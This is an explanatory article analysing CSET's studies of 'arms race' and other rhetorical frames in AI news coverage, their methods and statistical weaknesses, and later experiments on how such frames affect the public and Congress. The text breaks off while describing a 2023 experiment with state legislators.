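# CSET's "Mainframes" study and the effect of rhetorical frames on AI policy

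## The 2020 study of race language in AI news

"Mainframes: A Provisional Analysis of Rhetorical Frames in AI" examines how news outlets describe artificial intelligence (AI), particularly how often their articles present AI development as a race. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, published it in August 2020. The authors, Andrew Imbrie, James Dunham, Rebecca Gelles and Catherine Aiken, began with headlines from *Wired*, *The Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg that announced an AI "arms race", and asked how accurately such headlines represent elite opinion about AI.

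A rhetorical frame describes a subject in a way that stresses some of its features and so suggests what the problem is and what someone should do about it. Suppose a Chinese laboratory releases a program that reads chest X-rays as well as a specialist does. One newspaper reports that China has pulled ahead of the United States in medical AI. Another reports that hospitals short of radiologists may soon have help, if regulators can establish that the program is safe. Both reports may be accurate, but readers of the first will see that the United States is behind and that the obvious remedy is money for American laboratories, while readers of the second will see a shortage of doctors and a remedy that starts with testing.

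The first newspaper uses what CSET calls the Competition frame, or race frame, which describes AI development as a race between two or more actors. The actors may be states or companies, and the description may or may not use military terms. CSET studied only this frame in 2020 and added three others in 2021.

### The dispute over the "AI arms race"

Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding (2018) reported in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a review essay for *Foreign Affairs*, that a Google search for "AI arms race" returned fewer than 300 results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by November 2018. They were reviewing *AI Superpowers* by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who predicted that China would soon match or overtake the United States. The reviewers thought Lee overrated China. They pointed to a Chinese semiconductor fund that other analysts had cited at $150 billion but that had invested only $12 billion since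 2014. They argued that such exaggeration encourages the belief that one country's gain must be the other's loss, and that governments with this belief may deploy accident-prone weapons too early.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) had raised a similar worry in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, but conceded more to the other side. They wrote that race rhetoric reflects real shifts in strategy, as companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted global leadership. They worried that either the talk of a race or an actual race could reward cutting corners on safety or raise the risk of conflict.

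Other critics said the arms-race description was false. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019), which published an article by Heather Roff, summarized it as calling the arms-race view inaccurate and potentially dangerous. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) could not see what "winning" at machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, would mean for a country. They described it as a set of statistical tools that can recognize objects in photographs or compose symphonies. They did want the United States to outpace its rivals in military and intelligence uses, but they also made the practical objection that a government that sees an arms race will be slower to share data and software, even for work on disasters or pandemics.

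*The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, took a middle position. It predicted many AI arms races among many countries, rather than a single contest between the United States and China, because AI is a general-purpose technology like the combustion engine.

Crispin Rovere defended the term outright in The National Interest's *Explained* (2020). He wrote about existing programs that pursue one goal within fixed rules, not hypothetical machines with goals of their own. AlphaZero, given only the rules of chess, played against itself for nine hours and then beat Stockfish, the strongest chess engine of the day, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none. Other programs had beaten professionals at poker, where players must act on incomplete information. Rovere considered this a superhuman capacity to think strategically that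 would give whoever led in it an advantage in every conflict.

The games are good evidence of ability where the rules are fixed and everyone agrees on what counts as a win, but wars meet neither condition. Rovere also argued that the prize is large, which is a separate question from whether an arms race is under way.

Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) later took up that second matter, using the scholar Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race. Wallace's definition requires two or more rivals to increase their military spending abnormally fast, by more than 10 percent a year rather than the normal 4 to 5 percent. Scharre cited an estimate of $5 billion for American defense research on AI in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. Even if the Pentagon had doubled that sum in a year, its total budget would have grown by less than one percent.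 AI spending on that scale therefore could not amount to an arms race by Wallace's definition, though the estimate covers only one country in one year. Scharre still regarded the military competition as dangerous.

### The harms CSET expected

Imbrie and his co-authors agreed with the critics. They argued that the arms-race narrative hides which uses of AI deserve priority and how the United States could shape norms and standards for the technology. They thought the perception of a race could lead great powers to neglect safety and security, and that arms-race dynamics may hinder cooperation and make miscalculation more likely where militaries use AI-enabled equipment.

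These are the study's premises, which the authors supported by citing earlier essays. They did not test the premises, and could not have done so by counting newspaper articles. Researchers have since run experiments on whether arms-race messages change opinions.

Scharre has given the fullest account of how the safety harm might come about. In CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), he had already argued that the arms-race narrative creates risks of its own. His 2021 article describes how officials who believe a rival is about to field a system could shorten testing to get there first, and so put an unreliable system into service. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft whose managers, under schedule pressure, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The case supports the later steps of his account, since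 pressure did shorten the testing. But the program manager blamed a funding deadline, and the case involved no foreign rival or race rhetoric, so it doesn't support the first step, in which the way people talk puts pressure on officials.

"Mainframes" also assumes that rhetoric is a "barometer" of public and elite opinion, which would show whether attitudes were growing more cooperative or more competitive. It adds that opinion makers use language to influence others and to justify new investments. Both can be true, but together they make a count of race language hard to interpret. A senator who wants money for a research program may speak of a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957, whatever she privately believes about China. More race language in the news could mean that elites have become more competitive in outlook, or that a few of them are campaigning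 harder.

### How the authors counted

The study covers more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019. They came from Reuters, the global news agency; Defense One, an American site on military affairs; and *Foreign Affairs*, the American journal of foreign policy. The authors looked for five kinds of race language:

- military competition ("arms race")
- historical competition ("Cold War", "Sputnik moment")
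- territorial competition ("supremacy in Europe")
- competition for resources ("battle for talent")
- any other competition ("AI rivalry", "two-man contest")

They then labeled the purpose for which an article used the frame. Motivation means that the frame serves as a reason to change the status quo. An article that uses it for explanation describes the state of the world as a competition, and one that uses it for critique questions the frame itself. Elsa Kania's piece for Defense One (2018), "The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race", is a plausible real case of critique. Some invented sentences show how the two sets of labels combine:

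| Invented sentence | Kind of language | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| "Unless Congress doubles the research budget, we will lose the AI arms race." | Military | Motivation |
| "The two search companies are locked in a battle for AI engineers, and salaries have doubled." | Resources | Explanation |
| "Talk of an AI Cold War ignores how many papers Chinese and American scientists write together." | Historical | Critique |
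| "The ministry will spend $200 million on AI for hospitals." | None | None |

These distinctions are less clear in news reports. If a senator says the first sentence at a Senate hearing and a Reuters reporter quotes it in a neutral account, the senator's purpose is to motivate but the reporter's is to explain, so a coder has to decide which purpose to record.

*RheFrameDetect* (2021) describes the coding in more detail. Ghosh and Loustaunau, the two contractors who wrote it, used CSET's articles to train software that finds the frame automatically. CSET analysts first picked out examples by hand and helped write a guide. Annotators at SPi Global, a commercial annotation firm, then read about 19,000 documents and decided whether each one discussed AI, even in passing, and whether it used the frame. If it did, they marked the paragraphs and the exact words.

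Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Contending Frames*, the follow-up to "Mainframes", that they had annotated 10,000 articles from the LexisNexis news database for the first study, which appears to conflict with the figure of 4,000. Ghosh and Loustaunau list two separate batches, 4,088 articles discussing AI from the three outlets and 10,000 articles from LexisNexis. The findings published in 2020 refer only to the three outlets, so the researchers appear to have annotated the LexisNexis articles but left them out of those results.

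Ghosh and Loustaunau's examples show that the Competition frame was broad. A sentence about a "great power rivalry" over technological supremacy counts, but so does a report that the Chinese company iFlyTek often beats Facebook and IBM in speech-processing contests. "Trade war" does not count because the war is not about AI, yet a sentence about China outpacing other countries in 5G, a mobile network technology, does. Another paragraph, about a contest in which robots had to climb out of a car, was labeled because it contains the word "competition". It does not seem to present AI development as a race. The total for the Competition frame is therefore a poor guide to how often anyone wrote about an arms race.

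Some media scholars distrust such measures on principle. *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) cites the complaint that definitions of framing based on emphasis are too loose to be useful, and responds with four conditions that a frame should meet. It should have identifiable language, appear commonly in journalism, be easy to tell apart from other frames, and be recognizable to people other than the researcher. The 2020 study examined only one frame, so its authors could not check whether that frame was easy to tell apart from others.

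Coder agreement is relevant to the fourth. Two annotators independently read a tenth of the documents, and Ghosh and Loustaunau report 97 percent agreement on articles and 87 percent on paragraphs. The frame is rare, so coders can often agree by chance. Two people who each marked 7 percent of items at random would agree on about 87 percent of them, mostly items that neither marked. The article figure is well above that level. The paragraph figure, if it is a plain percentage, is no better than chance, since about 7 percent of the paragraphs carried the label. Ghosh and Loustaunau do not specify the measure, so the paragraph result may be more reliable than it looks. Neither figure covers the labels for purpose.

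### What they found

The number of articles using the frame grew after 2012, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015 and then declined. Explanation was the main purpose throughout, although a growing share of articles used the frame for motivation or critique. Those two purposes were more common in Defense One, which mixes news with opinion, than in Reuters.

"Mainframes" also recorded who was associated with the frame. Its motivational use was most often linked to people from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense in the United States, and to the French and Russian governments abroad. The companies that came up most often were American, Japanese, Finnish, Indian and Chinese. Association is a weak relation, and a single widely quoted remark can produce many associations. Russia's place on the list may be partly due to Vladimir Putin's 2017 statement that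 the leader in AI would "become the ruler of the world."

Ghosh and Loustaunau's totals give a sense of how much material lies behind these findings:

| Source | Articles discussing AI | Articles using the frame | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 3,496 | 249 | 7.1% |
| Defense One | 537 | 43 | 8.0% |
| *Foreign Affairs* | 55 | 1 | 1.8% |
| Three outlets together | 4,088 | 293 | 7.2% |
| LexisNexis batch | 9,984 | 649 | 6.5% |

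Reuters accounts for 85 percent of the race articles from the three outlets, so the trend over time is largely a trend at Reuters. The contrast in purposes rests on 43 articles from Defense One. The annotators marked only one article from *Foreign Affairs*, but the journal ran both the essay by Zwetsloot and colleagues and Scharre's *Killer Apps*, subtitled "The Real Dangers of an AI Arms Race", within the study's period. Either the collection lacked one of the two essays or the annotators missed one.

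The 2015 peak calls for caution for the same reason. The 293 articles average fewer than 40 a year, and the early years had fewer than the later ones. If Reuters and the others had published 100 AI articles in 2015 and the underlying rate was a steady 7 percent, chance alone could have put the observed share anywhere from about 2 to 12 percent. The frame is also broad. The paragraph about robots leaving a car fits the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, which a Pentagon research agency held in June 2015. Ghosh and Loustaunau do not identify the outlet, but a few articles like it would have raised that year's share without mentioning rivalry between nations. According to search figures from Zwetsloot and colleagues, the phrase "AI arms race" was still rare in 2015, so it can hardly explain the peak.

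The number of articles that use the race frame can rise while their share of AI coverage falls, as long as AI coverage as a whole grows faster. Suppose outlets publish 100 articles on AI in one year and 12 use the race frame. A few years later they publish 600, and 48 use it. The share has dropped from 12 to 8 percent, but the count has quadrupled, so a reader who follows AI news closely now meets the frame four times as often.

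"Mainframes" concluded from the falling share that reporting on AI had become "more sophisticated and diverse". The invented figures show why this does not follow. Suppose that 400 of the 600 later articles are company earnings reports that mention AI once, and that the earlier year had none of these. The race frame would then appear in 24 percent of the 200 articles that discuss AI in any depth, twice the earlier share. It would have become more common in substantive coverage even though its share of all articles fell. To measure sophistication, someone would have to read articles without the frame from early and late years and judge how well they explain the technology.

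In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie and colleagues softened the claim, writing only that the decline "may indicate" more diverse and sophisticated reporting. Diversity, at least, can be measured, but only by looking for more than one frame.

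## The 2021 comparison of four frames

For *Contending Frames*, published in May 2021, Imbrie and colleagues looked through AI articles from many outlets and chose three more frames to compare with the race frame. They wanted to include both economic and military themes, and both hopeful and fearful accounts of AI. They also replaced the first study's annotators with an automatic search for set phrases. This let them cover far more news, but each frame now depended on its list of phrases.

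### How the search worked

"Mainframes" drew on 7.9 million English-language articles in the LexisNexis database, published by 325 American news outlets, newswires and trade publications between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 125,567 contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The study searched those for phrases tied to each frame and found that 3,207, or 2.6 percent, matched at least one.

| Frame | What it describes | Some of the search terms |
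|---|---|---|
| Competition | AI development as a race between two or more actors | "Sputnik", "arms race", "battle", "competition", "conflict", "rivalry", "superiority", "strategic advantage", each close to a mention of AI |
| Killer Robots | Weapons that select and attack targets without human supervision | "killer robots", "slaughterbots", "laws of war", "human control", "autonomy", "existential risk"; also "ban" close to a mention of AI |
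| World Without Work | AI replacing human labor instead of assisting it | "mass joblessness", "livelihoods", "fourth industrial revolution", "winners and losers"; also "replace" close to "job" |
| Economic Gold Rush | AI as a source of great productivity and wealth | "productivity dividend", "AI revolution", "golden opportunity" |

For the Competition frame, "close" meant within 20 characters, about the length of three or four short words. "AI arms race" meets this rule. But the rule would miss a paragraph that annotators had earlier marked by hand, which Ghosh and Loustaunau reprint. It describes Amazon, Microsoft and IBM investing in "Artificial Intelligence in the cloud" and then calls this the biggest battle on the internet, with "battle" about 40 characters after the mention of AI. The rule would also pick up phrases that have nothing to do with a race, such as "Hospitals use AI to battle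 cancer" or an advertisement telling shopkeepers to "use AI for strategic advantage".

"Mainframes" left "terminator" off its Killer Robots list because the word brought in too many irrelevant articles, though it still appeared in 71 of the articles that other terms had caught. The study kept some terms that seem just as loose. Both an article about layoffs and an optimistic note to investors may mention the "fourth industrial revolution", and the outlet with the most World Without Work articles was Seeking Alpha, an investment site. The definition of World Without Work is also loose, covering both forecasts of mass unemployment and the argument that AI will help Japan and China cope with low birth rates.

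### What the search found

The Competition frame was the most common of the four, and in 2020 it appeared about as often as the other three put together.

| Frame | Articles, 2012–2020 | Articles in 2020 | Share of AI articles, 2012–2019 (calculated) | Share of AI articles, 2020 | Peak year by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 0.6% | 0.5% | 2015 |
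| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 2015 |

The totals add up to 3,540, more than the 3,207 articles, because an article with two frames counts under both.

Imbrie and colleagues did not publish averages for 2012–2019, but these can be calculated from the other figures. If 728 articles were 1.3 percent of the AI articles of 2020, there were about 56,000 AI articles that year, or about 45 percent of the nine-year total. That leaves roughly 69,500 for the first eight years. Dividing each frame's count for those years by 69,500 gives its average share. The averages don't show peaks in individual years, but they show that only Killer Robots had a very different share in 2020 than in the earlier period.

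"Mainframes" notes that Killer Robots peaked in a year of heavy publicity by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban on such weapons. It links a smaller rise in 2017 to *Slaughterbots*, a short film that went viral after being shown at a United Nations weapons meeting. The second link is easy to believe, since the film's title was one of the search terms.

Politicians and technology executives appeared in these articles far more often than academics and computer scientists. Donald Trump was the most frequently named person in Competition and World Without Work articles, and Elon Musk in Killer Robots articles. Google was the most frequently named organization in Competition and Killer Robots articles, and Amazon in World Without Work articles.

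Companies made up 56 percent of the mentions of organizations in Competition articles, American government bodies 17 percent and foreign governments 1.4 percent. "Mainframes" at one point calls these figures shares of articles, but the categories add up to nearly 100 percent, so they must be shares of mentions. Reporters often write "China" without naming a ministry, which probably lowers the foreign figure. Even so, much of what the study counted as an AI race was ordinary business rivalry.

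### Missed articles and false matches

"Mainframes" checked a sample of 250 articles to find out what its search had missed, and found six that used one of the frames. About 122,000 articles had no match. If the sample was drawn at random from these and judged correctly, the same rate of 2.4 percent implies that the search missed about 2,900 articles, nearly as many as it found. Because this estimate rests on only six articles, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 1,100 and 6,300.

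The earlier hand coding suggests an even larger gap. Annotators had found the Competition frame in 6.5 percent of a batch of LexisNexis articles about AI, while the phrase search found it in 1.4 percent. At the higher rate, there would be about 8,200 Competition articles instead of 1,702. The 250 sampled articles should then have contained about 13 missed cases of Competition alone, but they yielded six across all four frames. Chance would rarely produce a difference that big. The batch may have been unusual, since Ghosh and Loustaunau do not explain how it was chosen, or the annotators may have applied a more generous standard. For example, they had applied the frame to a remark that Amazon was "so far ahead of everybody else", which contains none of the listed race words. The 1,702 is therefore a count of articles containing certain stock phrases, and a poor estimate of how many presented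 AI as a race.

Imbrie and colleagues gave no rate for the opposite error, articles that matched a phrase but did not use the frame. Nobody can correct the totals without that rate, because false matches raise the totals while missed articles lower them, and both error rates may differ from frame to frame.

"Mainframes" also bases one of its recommendations on the unmatched articles. It reports that more than 95 percent of AI articles used none of the four frames "or any identifiable frame", and infers that policymakers may have room to shape public discussion. But an endnote describes the sampled articles differently: some used a frame outside the four, some were advertising and some mentioned AI only in passing. An article that warns of biased algorithms, for instance, has a frame, though not one this search covered.

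### Press releases and absent newspapers

The largest source in the collection was PR Newswire, a press release distributor. It and two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied 43 percent of the AI articles. The three account for 30 percent of the Competition total and 45 percent of the Gold Rush total, but only 11 percent of World Without Work and 8 percent of Killer Robots. Companies pay for these releases and seldom use them to say that their products will eliminate jobs.

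*The New York Times* published 121 Killer Robots articles and seven Gold Rush articles, almost the reverse of PR Newswire, which had 27 and 208. By the study's rounded figures, roughly 8 percent of the about 3,800 *Times* articles mentioning AI matched a frame, compared with 2 percent at PR Newswire. The overall share of 2.6 percent therefore doesn't describe either newspapers or publicity very well.

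Some important outlets were missing, including *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post*, *MIT Technology Review* and *The Verge*. CSET's *Mainframes* had opened with a *Journal* headline about an AI arms race, and the larger study could not have counted that article. Imbrie and colleagues acknowledged the gap, recommended "some caution", and said adding or removing sources would change the results.

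### The claim of convergence

*Contending Frames* concludes that general news outlets appear to have converged on the Competition frame while specialist outlets grew more diverse in their framing. It warns that this could undermine work on global AI standards and cooperation on testing and safety.

Convergence would mean that outlets had become more alike over time. The evidence offered for this is that Competition remained the largest of the four frames, at 1.3 percent of AI articles. That share was slightly below the average for the previous eight years. The 2021 study describes a peak in 2015, then a decline and a levelling out, and calls this pattern consistent with CSET's first study. If race language followed much the same course in the specialist and the general press, there is no contrast between them to explain.

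The first study's outlets weren't especially specialist either. The authors cite Defense One and *Foreign Affairs* as examples of publications for a foreign-policy audience, but most of that study's race articles came from Reuters, a general news agency. The two studies also measured the frame differently, one using human readers and the other using phrases, so the fall from about 7 percent in the first to 1.3 percent in the second can't be taken as a trend.

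The competition frame leads the other three by a wide margin, partly because "Mainframes" defines it broadly. It covers states and companies, weapons and hiring, and its search terms include words as common as "competition". "Mainframes" suggests that future researchers separate rivalry between states from competition for talent among private companies. If the study had done so itself, the lead might have been much smaller.

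Imbrie and colleagues also speculated that foreign-policy writers had hardened their language between 2012 and 2015, and that this had encouraged a wider audience to see AI as a competition. Their evidence is too weak to confirm this. Both collections peaked in 2015, so yearly figures show no delay between specialists and everyone else. Defense One and *Foreign Affairs* together had only 44 race articles in eight years, too few to date a change precisely. A better test would track each group of outlets month by month, check whether changes in one regularly preceded changes in the other, and rule out events both covered, such as a head of state's speech on AI.

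### Threats and opportunities

The third conclusion of "Mainframes" is that frames about threats declined while frames about opportunities grew. Killer Robots and World Without Work are the declining threats, and Gold Rush is the growing opportunity. The Competition frame is harder to classify. "Mainframes" lists it among the frames that increased, which would make it an opportunity, but elsewhere treats it as a danger to international cooperation.

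The balance between threats and opportunities depends heavily on how Competition is classified. When it is counted as a threat, threats made up 77 percent of all frame uses in 2020, down from 84 percent in the earlier years. When it is counted as an opportunity, opportunities made up 73 percent, up from 63 percent. Framing shifted toward opportunities under both classifications, but a reader could conclude from the first that framed coverage of AI was mostly alarming and from the second that it was mostly hopeful.

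A change in the mix of sources could have produced some of that movement. If press releases became a larger part of the database, Killer Robots would lose share and Gold Rush would gain it even if no outlet changed what it wrote. Imbrie and colleagues reported that their conclusions did not depend on outlets that appeared only in 2020, but that check does not account for a press release service that was in the database throughout and sent out more releases over time.

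"Mainframes" suggests that the Gold Rush frame could affect efforts to regulate large technology companies because it often appears alongside them. AI companies account for 41 percent of the organizations named in Gold Rush articles, the highest figure for any frame. But nearly half the uses of the frame come from press release services, which companies pay to carry their announcements, so the association partly reflects companies promoting themselves.

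Nguyen and Hekman, by contrast, used an automated analysis of 3,098 news articles and found that AI became a ubiquitous subject in the mid-2010s and that coverage grew more critical over time. They looked for references to risk, a wider category than robot weapons and lost jobs. Coverage could easily have moved from killer robots to privacy and bias. If it did, Imbrie and colleagues would have recorded a fall in threat language even as Nguyen and Hekman recorded a rise in references to risk.

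Imbrie and colleagues proposed four more frames for study, having seen signs of the subjects they cover: Eye in the Sky, for surveillance and intelligence work; Speeding Bullet, for AI that speeds up warfare and decision-making; Wolf in Sheep's Clothing, for bias; and House of Cards, for systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions. All four could convey a threat, but the 2021 totals don't include them.

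### What later methods catch

A phrase search returns articles that merely mention AI along with those about it. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) searched 12 English-language news organizations for "AI" and "artificial intelligence" and found 48,201 articles, some of them about Air India. They then had a language model name each article's three central topics and kept the 8,924 articles (19 percent) that had AI among them. If the same proportion held for the 2021 study, about 23,000 of its articles would be about AI, and the Competition frame could appear in as many as 7 percent of those. This is only an illustration, because the outlets and years differ, but it shows that the low percentages depend strongly on which articles are counted in the total.

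Piper and Pearman, whose sources include *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post*, also asked two language models what moral each story conveyed. North American stories about AI stressed caution more than those from China, India and the Middle East, by 15 percentage points. The gap shrank to 5 points once the researchers allowed for how negative each article was. North American articles on other subjects were also more negative, so some of the negativity about AI reflects the region's journalism in general. This is a problem for CSET's idea that news language indicates attitudes to AI. The method is also limited because the two models agreed only moderately on which moral keywords were most prominent.

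A count also leaves out an outlet's national viewpoint. Nguyen et al. studied how *The Washington Post* and the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, portrayed the contest between China and the United States for leadership in AI. They analyzed 3,055 articles, also with a dictionary of terms, but added manual coding and software that recognizes the names of people, places and organizations. Both newspapers portrayed AI as versatile and full of potential. *The Washington Post* was more critical of it, while the Hong Kong newspaper presented it as a driver of economic growth and global influence. CSET's scheme would count an article about this contest from either newspaper as Competition.

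Grammar also matters, because "the program beat the doctors" and "the doctors used the program to beat the disease" share most of their words but give AI different roles. *Frame semantics* is a method from linguistics for identifying the kind of event a sentence describes and who does what in it. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), by Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund, uses this method to study sentences about AI. Piper and Pearman cite the paper as evidence that AI coverage has become more negative.

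*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), the largest of the later studies, analyzed 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1,391,195 posts by verified Twitter accounts. It used software to represent each word as a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar contexts, and then looked for clusters rather than starting with a list of frames. For newspapers, it kept the text within two sentences of an AI term, about 84 words per article, whereas CSET's race search had covered 20 characters to each side.

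Several of the clusters resemble CSET's frames, including ones the researchers labeled Killer Robots and Job Replacement. Others suggest that CSET had combined topics that writers treat separately. In the newspapers, "geopolitical" and "US-China" fall into one cluster and "competitive edge" and "competitive advantage" into another, though an article of either kind could count toward the Competition frame. The "fourth industrial revolution", which CSET took as a sign of the World Without Work frame, is in a separate cluster from job replacement. Bias and surveillance, two of the subjects that CSET had left for future work, also have their own clusters.

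A cluster of related words is still not a frame in CSET's sense, because words like "missiles" and "military" may occur together in an argument for or against autonomous weapons. Anthis and colleagues call their clusters building blocks, and they interviewed 57 AI professionals to learn how people combine them. One Indian data scientist compared today's AI companies to the British merchants who bought India's cotton cheaply and sold it back as cloth. He was describing a struggle for power over AI without using any of the listed race words. Stone's *Narrative Frames* (2026) offers a way to classify such comparisons, with 49 frames derived from 685 metaphors and 82 earlier studies.

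None of this work extends the 2021 count of race language. Anthis and colleagues plotted their clusters over time only for Twitter, and those data end in April 2023. Piper and Pearman's articles end in September 2024.

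## Tests of whether frames move the public and legislators

CSET's counts measure how often certain phrases appeared in the news, not whether they changed anyone's mind. Race language could affect policy through the public, if readers come to see AI as a race and their representatives respond to them. It could also affect policy directly, if a lobbyist or think tank makes the race argument to a legislator. Researchers have studied three of the effects involved: those of news on public opinion, of the public on policymakers, and of messages on the policymakers who receive them.

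### From news to public opinion

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested how Americans respond to arguments about an AI arms race. Every participant began with the same prompt. It reported that "leading analysts" believed an arms race was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. The control group read nothing more. Everyone else read one of three short news articles, each with a quotation:

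- A senior official of the National Security Council, which advises the president, supported heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk supported the claim that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking, the physicist, appeared in an article with the same warning about war, but spoke of using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then rated their agreement with two policy statements. One proposed more investment in military AI to keep the United States from falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other proposed working hard to cooperate with China, for example through joint research or common safety standards, even if this cost the United States some of its advantages.

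On average, people weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation. Their answers on the two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of -0.05. The articles quoting the official and Hawking made little difference. Zhang and Dafoe report that the article quoting Musk lowered agreement with military investment by 27 percent.

They don't explain what the 27 percent refers to. The share of people who agreed may have fallen by 27 percentage points, which would be a remarkable result for one short article, or an average score may have fallen by 27 percent, which might be a small change. For example, a fall in average agreement from 0.60 to 0.44 on a scale from -2 to 2 is a drop of 27 percent. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same change of opinion would be a fall from 3.60 to 3.44, or 4 percent.

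It is also unclear why the Musk article worked. The Hawking article made the same claim about war and had no clear effect, so the difference may lie in the speaker or in Hawking's appeal to common humanity. The result could also be due to chance. With three articles and two statements, there are six effects to estimate. If no article had any effect, at least one of six independent estimates would still pass the usual test of significance about a quarter of the time.

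The shared prompt matters more for the question of framing, because the control group had also read that an arms race was beginning. Zhang and Dafoe therefore compared people who had read only the race frame with people who had read it and then an argument about it. The prompt may already have pushed everyone toward supporting military spending, so that the official's article had little further effect. Testing the frame itself would require another group that read about the same American and Chinese investments with no mention of a race.

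A larger experiment in May 2024 found clearer effects, though on a different subject. The researchers divided about 3,000 Americans into a control group, a group that read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, and a group that read one of similar length on its risks. Participants answered on seven-point scales:

| Outcome | Effect of the benefits article | Effect of the risks article |
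|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will improve jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | -0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | -0.67 |
| Support for federal regulation | No reduction | +0.21 |

Warnings changed people's views more than promises did. But the researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and they could not apply that rule to the control group, which had no article. The remaining readers may have been more attentive than the control group, or more interested in AI. Comparing people who read warnings with those who read promises avoids most of this problem, and their support for developing AI still differed by 0.91 points.

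The articles covered jobs, medicine, policing and schools, not rivalry with China. They were also much longer than the phrases CSET counted. In an earlier experiment with single-sentence messages, 58 percent of people supported AI development with no message, 59 percent after a hopeful one and 55 percent after a frightening one. Seeing "AI arms race" once in a report on company earnings is closer to reading one of those messages than to reading a 400-word article.

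Two newer works come closer to the subject of rivalry, but neither isolates the effect of the race frame. Singer (2024), in *Public Opinion and National Security*, used surveys and natural experiments in Britain, Taiwan and Israel, and found that people become more willing to bear economic costs when their country faces technological competition from an adversary. That finding concerns the competition itself, which may affect people however journalists describe it. Cheng (2026), in *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, argues that the same nationalist feelings can make people reject foreign AI and support AI made at home. This argument concerns a product's country of origin rather than the description of AI as a race.

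*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a pilot study with 42 participants, found that people gave a higher chance of the United States and China moving most AI research into a jointly monitored project after being shown a scenario of national conflict driven by AI. The estimate rose from 13 to 20 percent. With so few participants this is only a hint, and the study measured what people expect to happen, not what they want. The result is still a reason not to assume that talk of conflict always makes cooperation seem less likely.

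### From the public to policymakers

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) examined whether members of Congress take up the subjects the public discusses. He searched for words tied to three frames in about 4.9 million posts on Twitter (now X) with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. The innovation frame resembles CSET's Economic Gold Rush, the ethics frame covers matters such as bias, rights and safety, and the competition frame mainly concerns the danger of losing to China.

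He first compared activity within the same week. The table shows how much congressional posts changed, relative to their usual number, when public posts rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they typically varied. The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least that strong if no link existed.

| Subject | Public posts | Posts by Congress | Change in posts by Congress | p-value |
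|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 4,895,518 | 1,477 | +22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 925,642 | 417 | +20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 242,804 | 413 | +13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 189,640 | 187 | +3.7% | 0.733 |

When two groups become more active in the same week, either could be influencing the other. Schiff therefore also used vector autoregression, which predicts each group's activity from the earlier activity of all the groups and so indicates whose changes tend to come first. Using activity from the two preceding weeks, he found much the same pattern. The public led Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics or competition, and Congress did not lead the public.

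Even if the public takes up a topic before legislators do, that doesn't prove it influenced them. If a company releases a striking new program on a Friday, enthusiasts will post about it that evening, while a congressional office may need until the following week to approve a statement. The public would then appear to lead even if no one in the office had read any public posts. Schiff warns against a strictly causal reading. He also notes that his "public", people who used the hashtag #AI, probably differs from the academics and civil society groups that concentrate on AI ethics.

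The results for individual frames are less certain than the overall result. Congress posted about competition only 187 times in three years, so a modest public influence would have been hard to detect. The estimates for innovation and ethics are fairly close, although only the innovation estimate was statistically significant, so the results don't justify concluding that Congress listens to the public on innovation but ignores it on ethics.

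Schiff also tested the direct connection between news and Congress. More AI coverage in the *Times* was associated with a 13 percent rise in congressional posts about AI, but for the competition frame the rise was under 4 percent and could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence that race language in the news has no effect on legislators, because his word list was so broad that weekly counts of competition articles mostly track weekly counts of all AI articles. The list found the competition frame in 69 percent of the *Times* articles, whereas CSET's search matched only about 8 percent of the newspaper's AI articles to any of its four frames.

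The share of Congress's AI posts about competition grew from almost none to about a quarter between 2017 and 2019. Schiff suggests that policymakers may be listening to military and geopolitical experts on this subject instead of the public, but he can't confirm this because his data don't include those experts.

### From a message to a policymaker

Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested this more direct route in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, an experiment run with an AI think tank. In late 2021, they emailed different messages to more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States and compared the responses. Each email contained a story, expert information or, as a control, basic background on the think tank. Each also used one of two frames, technological competition or the ethics of AI.

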